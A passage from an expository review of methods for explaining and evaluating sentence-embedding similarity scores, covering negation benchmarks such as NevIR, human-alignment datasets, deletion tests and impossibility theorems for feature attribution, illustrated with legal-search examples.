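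If a program can recover a short text almost completely from its embedding, a sufficiently powerful probe could determine nearly any property of that text, so finding one more property in the embedding is weak evidence about how the encoder compares texts. Morris and colleagues also added random noise to embeddings. At one noise level, search quality fell by about 2 percent, but the overlap between reconstructed and original texts fell to 13 percent of its earlier value. The inversion method apparently relied on small differences between embeddings that hardly affect search ranking. The noise may not have destroyed these details, so a better inversion method might still recover the text.

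### Nouns, roles and human ratings

To find out what affects the ranking, researchers have to test the score itself. Nikolaev and Padó did this with controlled sentences and found that the encoders favor shared participants. Their results imply, for example, that "The landlord sued the tenant" would score as more similar to "The landlord thanked the tenant", which has the same participants, than to "The baker sued the plumber", which has the same action. Shared nouns also mattered more than long descriptions of the nouns or added details such as time and place, and who did what to whom made little difference.

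Nikolaev and Padó tested encoders from 2023 or earlier. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) provides indirect evidence about newer ones, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It fitted a formula that rebuilds the embedding of a simple sentence from its words and their roles as subject, verb or object. The formula had to work for new combinations, such as "professor" as the subject when it had appeared only as an object in training. For Qwen3, the formula accounted for 93.5 percent of the variation between embeddings of such sentences.

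The embeddings therefore have a regular structure, but that figure doesn't show how much the roles contribute. If swapping subject and object moved an embedding only slightly, a formula could account for most of the variation while getting the roles wrong. The newer encoder could have the same bias toward nouns.

People are more sensitive to sentence structure than leading transformers are. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, collected human similarity ratings for STS3k, a set of systematically varied sentence pairs. According to Opitz and colleagues, the study found that the leading transformers matched the pattern of these ratings poorly. Fodor and colleagues also built a hybrid model combining several methods, which did better because it responded to certain changes in sentence structure as people do.

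This seems to conflict with encoders' high correlations on standard benchmarks, where Opitz and Frank's graph metrics did much worse than an encoder. The choice of sentences probably explains the difference. In ordinary text, sentences with similar meanings tend to mention the same things, so an encoder can do well by comparing nouns. Controlled pairs keep the nouns and change the structure, so comparing nouns doesn't help.

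Researchers also look for the part of an embedding that stores a property. Nastase and Merlo (2024) used specially built datasets to test for grammatical and semantic agreement. Opitz and colleagues summarise the results as showing that information about certain aspects of meaning is concentrated in particular regions of the embedding. Once researchers have found such a region, they can multiply two sentences' coordinates within it and add up the products to see how much the region contributes to the similarity score. In the tense example, the sum would be 0.0001 or −0.0001. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, search for a subspace in which the distances between sentences fit a given task. A good fit in the subspace doesn't show that the full embedding has the same distances, since the rest of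 the embedding also affects the score.

### Documents that differ by a negation

*NevIR* (2023) tests whether search models account for negation. Each item has two documents that differ by a negation and two queries, each matching only one of the documents. The model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries.

Guessing would pass a quarter of the items. A model that ignored negation completely would fail every item, because it would rank the same document first for both queries. If the test scored each query separately, that model would be right half the time, the same as guessing. Some published results are hard to compare because they score items differently. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), for example, divides every item into two separate choices.

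Most of the search models in the original NevIR study did no better than guessing, and many did worse. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments, added newer models and included ExcluIR, a second collection with queries that exclude something. Only networks that process the query and document together and language models that reorder a whole list of results performed reasonably well on both collections; models that compare separate embeddings did not.

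Negation does leave a trace in the scores, as *NSFL* (2026) shows with a simple adjustment. It takes twice the document's score for the negated query and subtracts the score for the same query without the negation. Suppose an encoder gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Query | "This decision is open to appeal" | "This decision is not open to appeal" |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions open to appeal | 0.80 | 0.76 |
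| Decisions not open to appeal | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Decisions not open to appeal, adjusted | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Before the adjustment, the first document ranks highest for both queries. Adding "not" to the query lowers that document's score by 0.02 and raises the other's by 0.01, which is too little to reverse the order. The adjustment doubles these changes, so the correct document ranks first for the query with "not". On NevIR, the adjustment improved the pass rate by 19 to 25 percent. The encoders therefore represented the negation but gave it too little weight.

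### Several methods, one finding

Opitz and colleagues recommend treating different methods as independent evidence, and use negation as their example. They cite NevIR, the controlled sentences of Nikolaev and Padó, and the attributions of Möller and colleagues, in which "poorly" lowered the score at some layers but not at the encoder's final output. S3BERT provides further support, because its encoder's similarity scores had almost no correlation with differences in negation before Opitz and Frank retrained it.

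These studies could go wrong for different reasons. Attributions depend on the choice of reference and layer, S3BERT's measure depends on a parser, and NevIR uses neither attributions nor a parser. The studies are therefore unlikely to all point to the same weakness by accident.

Many encoders have similar designs and training data, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests. Their shared weakness with negation may come from their training so far. *NevIR* reports that models improve significantly when their training data includes negation, so an encoder trained on many negated queries might not have this weakness.

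### From a dataset to one pair

If an encoder fails 80 percent of NevIR's items, a lawyer whose query includes "appeals not dismissed" has good reason to doubt the results, but can't tell whether the encoder mishandled negation in a particular case. Even a correct result may have ranked first for another reason, such as naming the same landlord and tenant as the query.

Average effects have the same limitation. Shared nouns may raise scores more than shared verbs do across thousands of sentences, but two court decisions with no parties in common can still have a high score for some other reason. Controlled sentences are also short. In a judgment of several thousand words, a single "not" may have even less effect than it does in NevIR's documents, or the judgment may state its outcome so often that it doesn't matter.

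The lawyer can test a single pair the same way by changing "not dismissed" to "dismissed" in the query and comparing the decision's scores before and after. If the score falls from 0.82 to 0.81, the negation had little effect on this match, but the test doesn't explain the rest of the score.

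## How can one tell whether an explanation is correct?

If changing "not dismissed" to "dismissed" lowers a decision's score only from 0.82 to 0.81, a faithful explanation should give "not" very little weight, because the word has little effect on the encoder's output. Many lawyers would call that explanation wrong because "not" reverses the outcome, but their objection applies to the encoder.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, its faithfulness and its utility, which is how well it helps people achieve their goal. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. Datasets of human judgments can be used to test plausibility, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the encoder, and testing utility requires studies with users.

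### Comparing explanations with human alignments

People can usually say which parts of two sentences correspond and how they differ. Lopez-Gazpio, Maritxalar and colleagues (*Why do you say they are similar?*, 2016) collected such judgments for about 1,500 sentence pairs from news headlines and image captions, which took 70 hours. They call the task interpretable semantic textual similarity. Annotators divided each sentence into short segments, linked the corresponding ones, and gave each link a label and a score of up to 5.

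In one pair of headlines about a fatal accident in Pakistan, the first reports 12 deaths and mentions a bus, while the second reports 10 and places the accident in the north-west. The annotators marked "killed" as equivalent in both (5), "12" and "10" as similar (4), and "in bus accident" as more specific than "in road accident" (4). Other labels mark opposites, such as "soar" and "slump", and segments that are related but not similar, such as "on the porch" and "on a couch".

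*SemEval-2016 Task 2* (Agirre, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2016) revised the annotations for a competition and enlarged the dataset to 2,927 pairs, including students' answers about electric circuits. When systems had to find the segments themselves, the best scored 0.55 out of 1 for links with the right labels and scores. A baseline that linked identical words and called every link equivalent scored 0.43.

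Opitz and colleagues think this dataset suits interaction attribution and set-based embeddings, which also link parts of two texts. A program could add up the attributions within each pair of segments and check whether the highest totals belong to the pairs that human annotators linked. The XPLAINSIM evaluation used word alignments in a similar way. But neither method produces labels such as "more specific", so this test would use only part of the annotation.

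The annotation has weaknesses too. Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators on only 20 sentence pairs. Agreement was high on the links (0.91 for headlines and 1.00 for captions) but lower when the labels also had to match (0.77 and 0.81). Of the 4,077 links in the original dataset, only 22 connect opposites, so a method could miss every opposite and still score well. Some links also depend on special knowledge. In the student answers, annotators treated "closed path" and "a path" as equivalent because the paths in that course are always closed. An encoder has no information about this convention, so a faithful explanation of its score might not include the link.

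### Comparing aspect scores with human ratings

In *C-STS*, Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate how similar two sentences are in one stated respect, called the condition. A sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer are rated 5 out of 5 for "the base of the object", since both use a similar board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled". The dataset has 18,908 ratings of image captions, and each pair usually has one high-similarity and one low-similarity condition. In a sample of 100 examples, three annotators had a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.61, which Deshpande and colleagues call substantial.

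They describe an ordinary similarity rating as a weighted sum,

overall similarity = Σ wᵢ × similarity in respect i,

in which each rater chooses the weights without stating them. S3BERT's overall score has the same form, with one term for each block of coordinates. Opitz and colleagues accordingly link this dataset with feature-based methods. For example, it could test S3BERT's quantity block on conditions such as "the number of people". It wouldn't test the block's weight in the overall score.

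The ratings are unreliable. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) rated the 2,834 validation examples again and changed 55 percent of the labels. They removed 214 examples because the condition could not be judged. In one of these, the condition was the colour of two cats, but only one caption mentioned a colour. The original annotators had rated it 2.

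Part of the 55 percent error rate that Tu and colleagues report comes from their stricter rules. For comparisons of numbers, they allowed only ratings of 1, 3 and 5, so an original 2 or 4 automatically counts as an error. But a rater who considers two people and three people fairly similar in number is not obviously mistaken. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, checked 300 examples by hand and judged 23 percent of the original ratings inaccurate, about a third of those seriously so.

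Zhang and colleagues also found sentences and conditions that occur in both the training and test sets, which can make a trained model look better than it is. They reworded the training conditions with GPT-4o and averaged the human ratings with those of two language models. Training on the new ratings instead of the old ones raised a model's correlation with human ratings from 69.4 to 73.9 (correlations multiplied by 100). Small differences between the scores of aspect embeddings on the original dataset may therefore come from the labels.

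### A deletion test with numbers

A deletion test checks an explanation's faithfulness by removing words, from most to least important according to the explanation, and recording the similarity score after each removal. If the words ranked highest do raise the score, it should fall quickly.

Suppose the query "appeal dismissed" and the headline "Court dismissed late appeal" have a similarity score of 0.80. Explanation A ranks the headline's words as "appeal", "dismissed", "court", "late". Explanation B ranks them as "court", "late", "appeal", "dismissed". The query stays the same throughout, and the scores are invented.

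| Words deleted from the headline | Score with A's order | Score with B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.55 |

A has the lower average, so it did better. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the most important words first, so the score should rise quickly. A's first two words, "dismissed appeal", score 0.72, compared with 0.25 for B's, "court late".

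The deletion test doesn't show that the encoder recognised the dismissal. Deleting only "dismissed" leaves "Court late appeal", a string of words that was probably rare in the encoder's training data. Suppose this lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.55, while replacing "dismissed" with "allowed" lowers it only to 0.78. The encoder then barely distinguishes the two outcomes, and most of the fall of 0.25 came from breaking the sentence or from removing any mention of a ruling. An explanation that ranked "dismissed" highly would still do well on the deletion test.

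Replacing words keeps the text natural, but the result depends on the replacement. For example, using "rejected" as the replacement would test something different from using "allowed". A careful test would try several replacements and report the results separately.

Pairs of words are harder to test because deleting a pair also removes each word's separate effect. In the earlier example, removing "kitten" and "cat" lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.20, but only 0.35 of that 0.60 fall depended on the two words being present together. A deletion curve for pairs could therefore favour an explanation that pairs two individually important but unrelated words. Comparing each listed pair with its interaction, calculated from the scores with both words, with each word alone and with neither, avoids this problem. It also allows a test of negative pairs, which should have negative interactions.

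Deletion tests also favour surrogates such as FIxLIP over methods such as BiLRP, which aren't fitted to scores for texts with missing words.

### Checking sums, random weights and known answers

Completeness requires the contributions to add up to the score, or to the difference between the score and a reference score. It is easy to check, but a method that assigned the whole score to the pair formed by the first word of each text, and zero to every other pair, would also pass.

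A randomised-weight check replaces some or all of the encoder's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the encoder learned. Heap and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that labels for sparse features scored about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones.

The choice of texts matters when comparing explanations for a trained encoder and a random one. A random encoder may still give similar vectors to two occurrences of "appeal", so a link between them could be correct for both encoders. A link between "kitten" and "cat" is a better test because an encoder has to learn that connection. Even then, a large change in the explanation shows only that it depends on the weights, and a method that generated arbitrary numbers from the weights would also pass.

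A stronger test uses planted ground truth. Researchers build a model that scores similarity for a known reason, then check whether the explanation identifies that reason. Eberle and colleagues did this with a network that matches digits, and Vasileiou and Eberle did it with a model that counts nouns. For legal search, a developer could train an encoder on matching decisions that always share an invented reference code, then check whether the explanations attribute the similarity to that code.

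The developer would first have to confirm that the encoder uses the code, for instance by adding the same code to unrelated decisions and checking that their similarity score rises. Otherwise, an explanation that correctly left out an unused code would fail the test. A method that finds such an obvious cause may still do worse on an ordinary encoder, whose scores depend on many weaker causes.

### What complete attributions cannot guarantee

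Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer some simple questions about a model. The proofs cover methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. These results are the mathematical limits that Opitz and colleagues cite.

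Complete here means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which may be one reference input or a collection of inputs. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the feature is now 1, the baseline is 0, and both models below give 0 at the baseline:

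| | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The attribution must be 1 for both A and B, because the single feature accounts for the whole difference between 1 and 0. Yet increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's, so one can't tell from a positive attribution whether increasing a feature will raise or lower the output.

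The main theorem generalises this under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the small range the user asks about. Second, the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't.

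Suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one kind, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether a small change to a feature's current value affects the output, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

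These are worst-case guarantees, and trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight standard tabular and image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing at both tasks. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The plain gradient is provably reliable for sufficiently small changes. In the table, it would be 1 for model A and −1 for model B.

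The theorem is about models with a single input, but the example extends to pairs. If A and B are encoders for one-word texts, with one number per word, and the second text's embedding is 1, the similarity scores are the outputs in the table. An attribution matrix for one word in each text has a single entry, which must equal the score of 1 for the attribution to be complete. A and B therefore have identical matrices, although increasing the first word's number raises one score and lowers the other.

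In longer texts, exact integrated Jacobians face the same limit on the total for each word. If the second text b stays fixed and the reference has a zero embedding, the values in the row for word s add up to

Σₜ A(s, t) = Σₖ cₖ(s) eₖ(b),

which is the sum of the ordinary integrated-gradients values for that word's vector. The individual entries contain more information than the row totals, and the single-input theorem doesn't settle how much they help.

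Real edits also differ from the small numerical changes in the theorem. A lawyer wants to know what happens if "dismissed" becomes "allowed", not if one coordinate of the word's vector increases slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to work for discrete features that can take more than a few values. Deletion-based surrogates give each word only two values, present or missing, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

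*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that different models can perform equally well. Suppose "court" and "judge" nearly always occur together, and one encoder relies more on "court" while an equally good one relies more on "judge". No single ranking of the two words can be right for both encoders. A firm that explains one fixed encoder can still rank them correctly, but the order might change when its supplier retrains the model.

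### Do explanations help people?

Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues ran two user studies, each with four people and the same 48 pairs of headlines. A program turned labelled links into sentences such as "'in bus accident' is a bit more specific than 'in road accident'".

In one study, native English speakers rated how similar the headlines in each pair were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the reference ratings when they saw no explanations, and 0.92 when they saw explanations based on the system's links. The researchers call the difference significant, but the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Participants always rated the pairs without explanations first, so practice may have improved their later ratings. The explanations also included an overall judgment such as "They are very similar", which could have suggested the right rating.

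In the other study, participants said whether they agreed with a teacher's grade for a student's headline. They agreed with 77 percent of the grades shown without explanations, 83 percent of those with the system's explanations and 94 percent of those with explanations based on human annotations. Only the last increase was significant. The grades came from the reference ratings, so none were deliberately wrong. Convincing explanations might have increased agreement with wrong grades too.

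Neither study asked people to predict or correct an embedding model. Opitz and colleagues' February 2025 survey lists datasets and controlled tests for evaluating explanations of similarity, but no such user study. The medical experts who worked with Bouchacourt and Brison did predict when a sparse feature would be active, but this tested whether they understood the labels, which is only one step towards predicting a ranking.

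In a more useful study, lawyers would see an explanation and predict which of two changes to a decision would lower its score more. The study would include cases where the search system was wrong. For comparison, a second group would see only the scores, and a third could see convincing but false explanations. If the third group did as well as the first, any benefit would not come from the explanations' content.

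### Why the results are hard to compare

Even two accurate explanations may answer different questions. The table lists results from earlier experiments on three kinds of method.

| Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 74 percent of yes answers match a language model's | Whether a named dimension records what its name says | Which words led to the answer |
| An F1 score of 63.8 for word links in multilingual E5 | Whether linked words match human alignments | Whether the links determine the score |
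| 89 percent accuracy for a probe that predicts tense | Whether the embedding contains the tense | Whether tense affects the score |

Ranking the methods by these percentages would make no sense. The same is true of measures of length, because cognitive load is the number of shared answers, and a probe has no obvious equivalent.

A 2025 framework in Sun's thesis uses the same criteria to evaluate highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer passages. In a fact-checking example, highlighting "Rodney" marks the word as important, while highlighting a pair can also show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence. The framework compares these kinds of highlighting directly with each other, but not with named dimensions or probes.

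One could test many of the methods the same way, by using them to predict the effect of an edit. Suppose a developer wants to know how much removing "late" from a decision would lower its score. An embedding made of yes/no answers allows a prediction if a reader can tell which answers would change. An attribution matrix suggests the total for "late" as the prediction, and a surrogate's formula gives one too. A probe alone gives no prediction, because it doesn't show how the property affects the score. The developer could then compare each prediction with the actual change in the encoder's score.

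Running the encoder again shows the effect of a single edit, so no explanation is needed. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude from their theorems that once the question is precise, querying the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method. An explanation has to prove useful where direct queries are impractical, for instance when a lawyer doesn't know which of a judgment's several thousand words to change.
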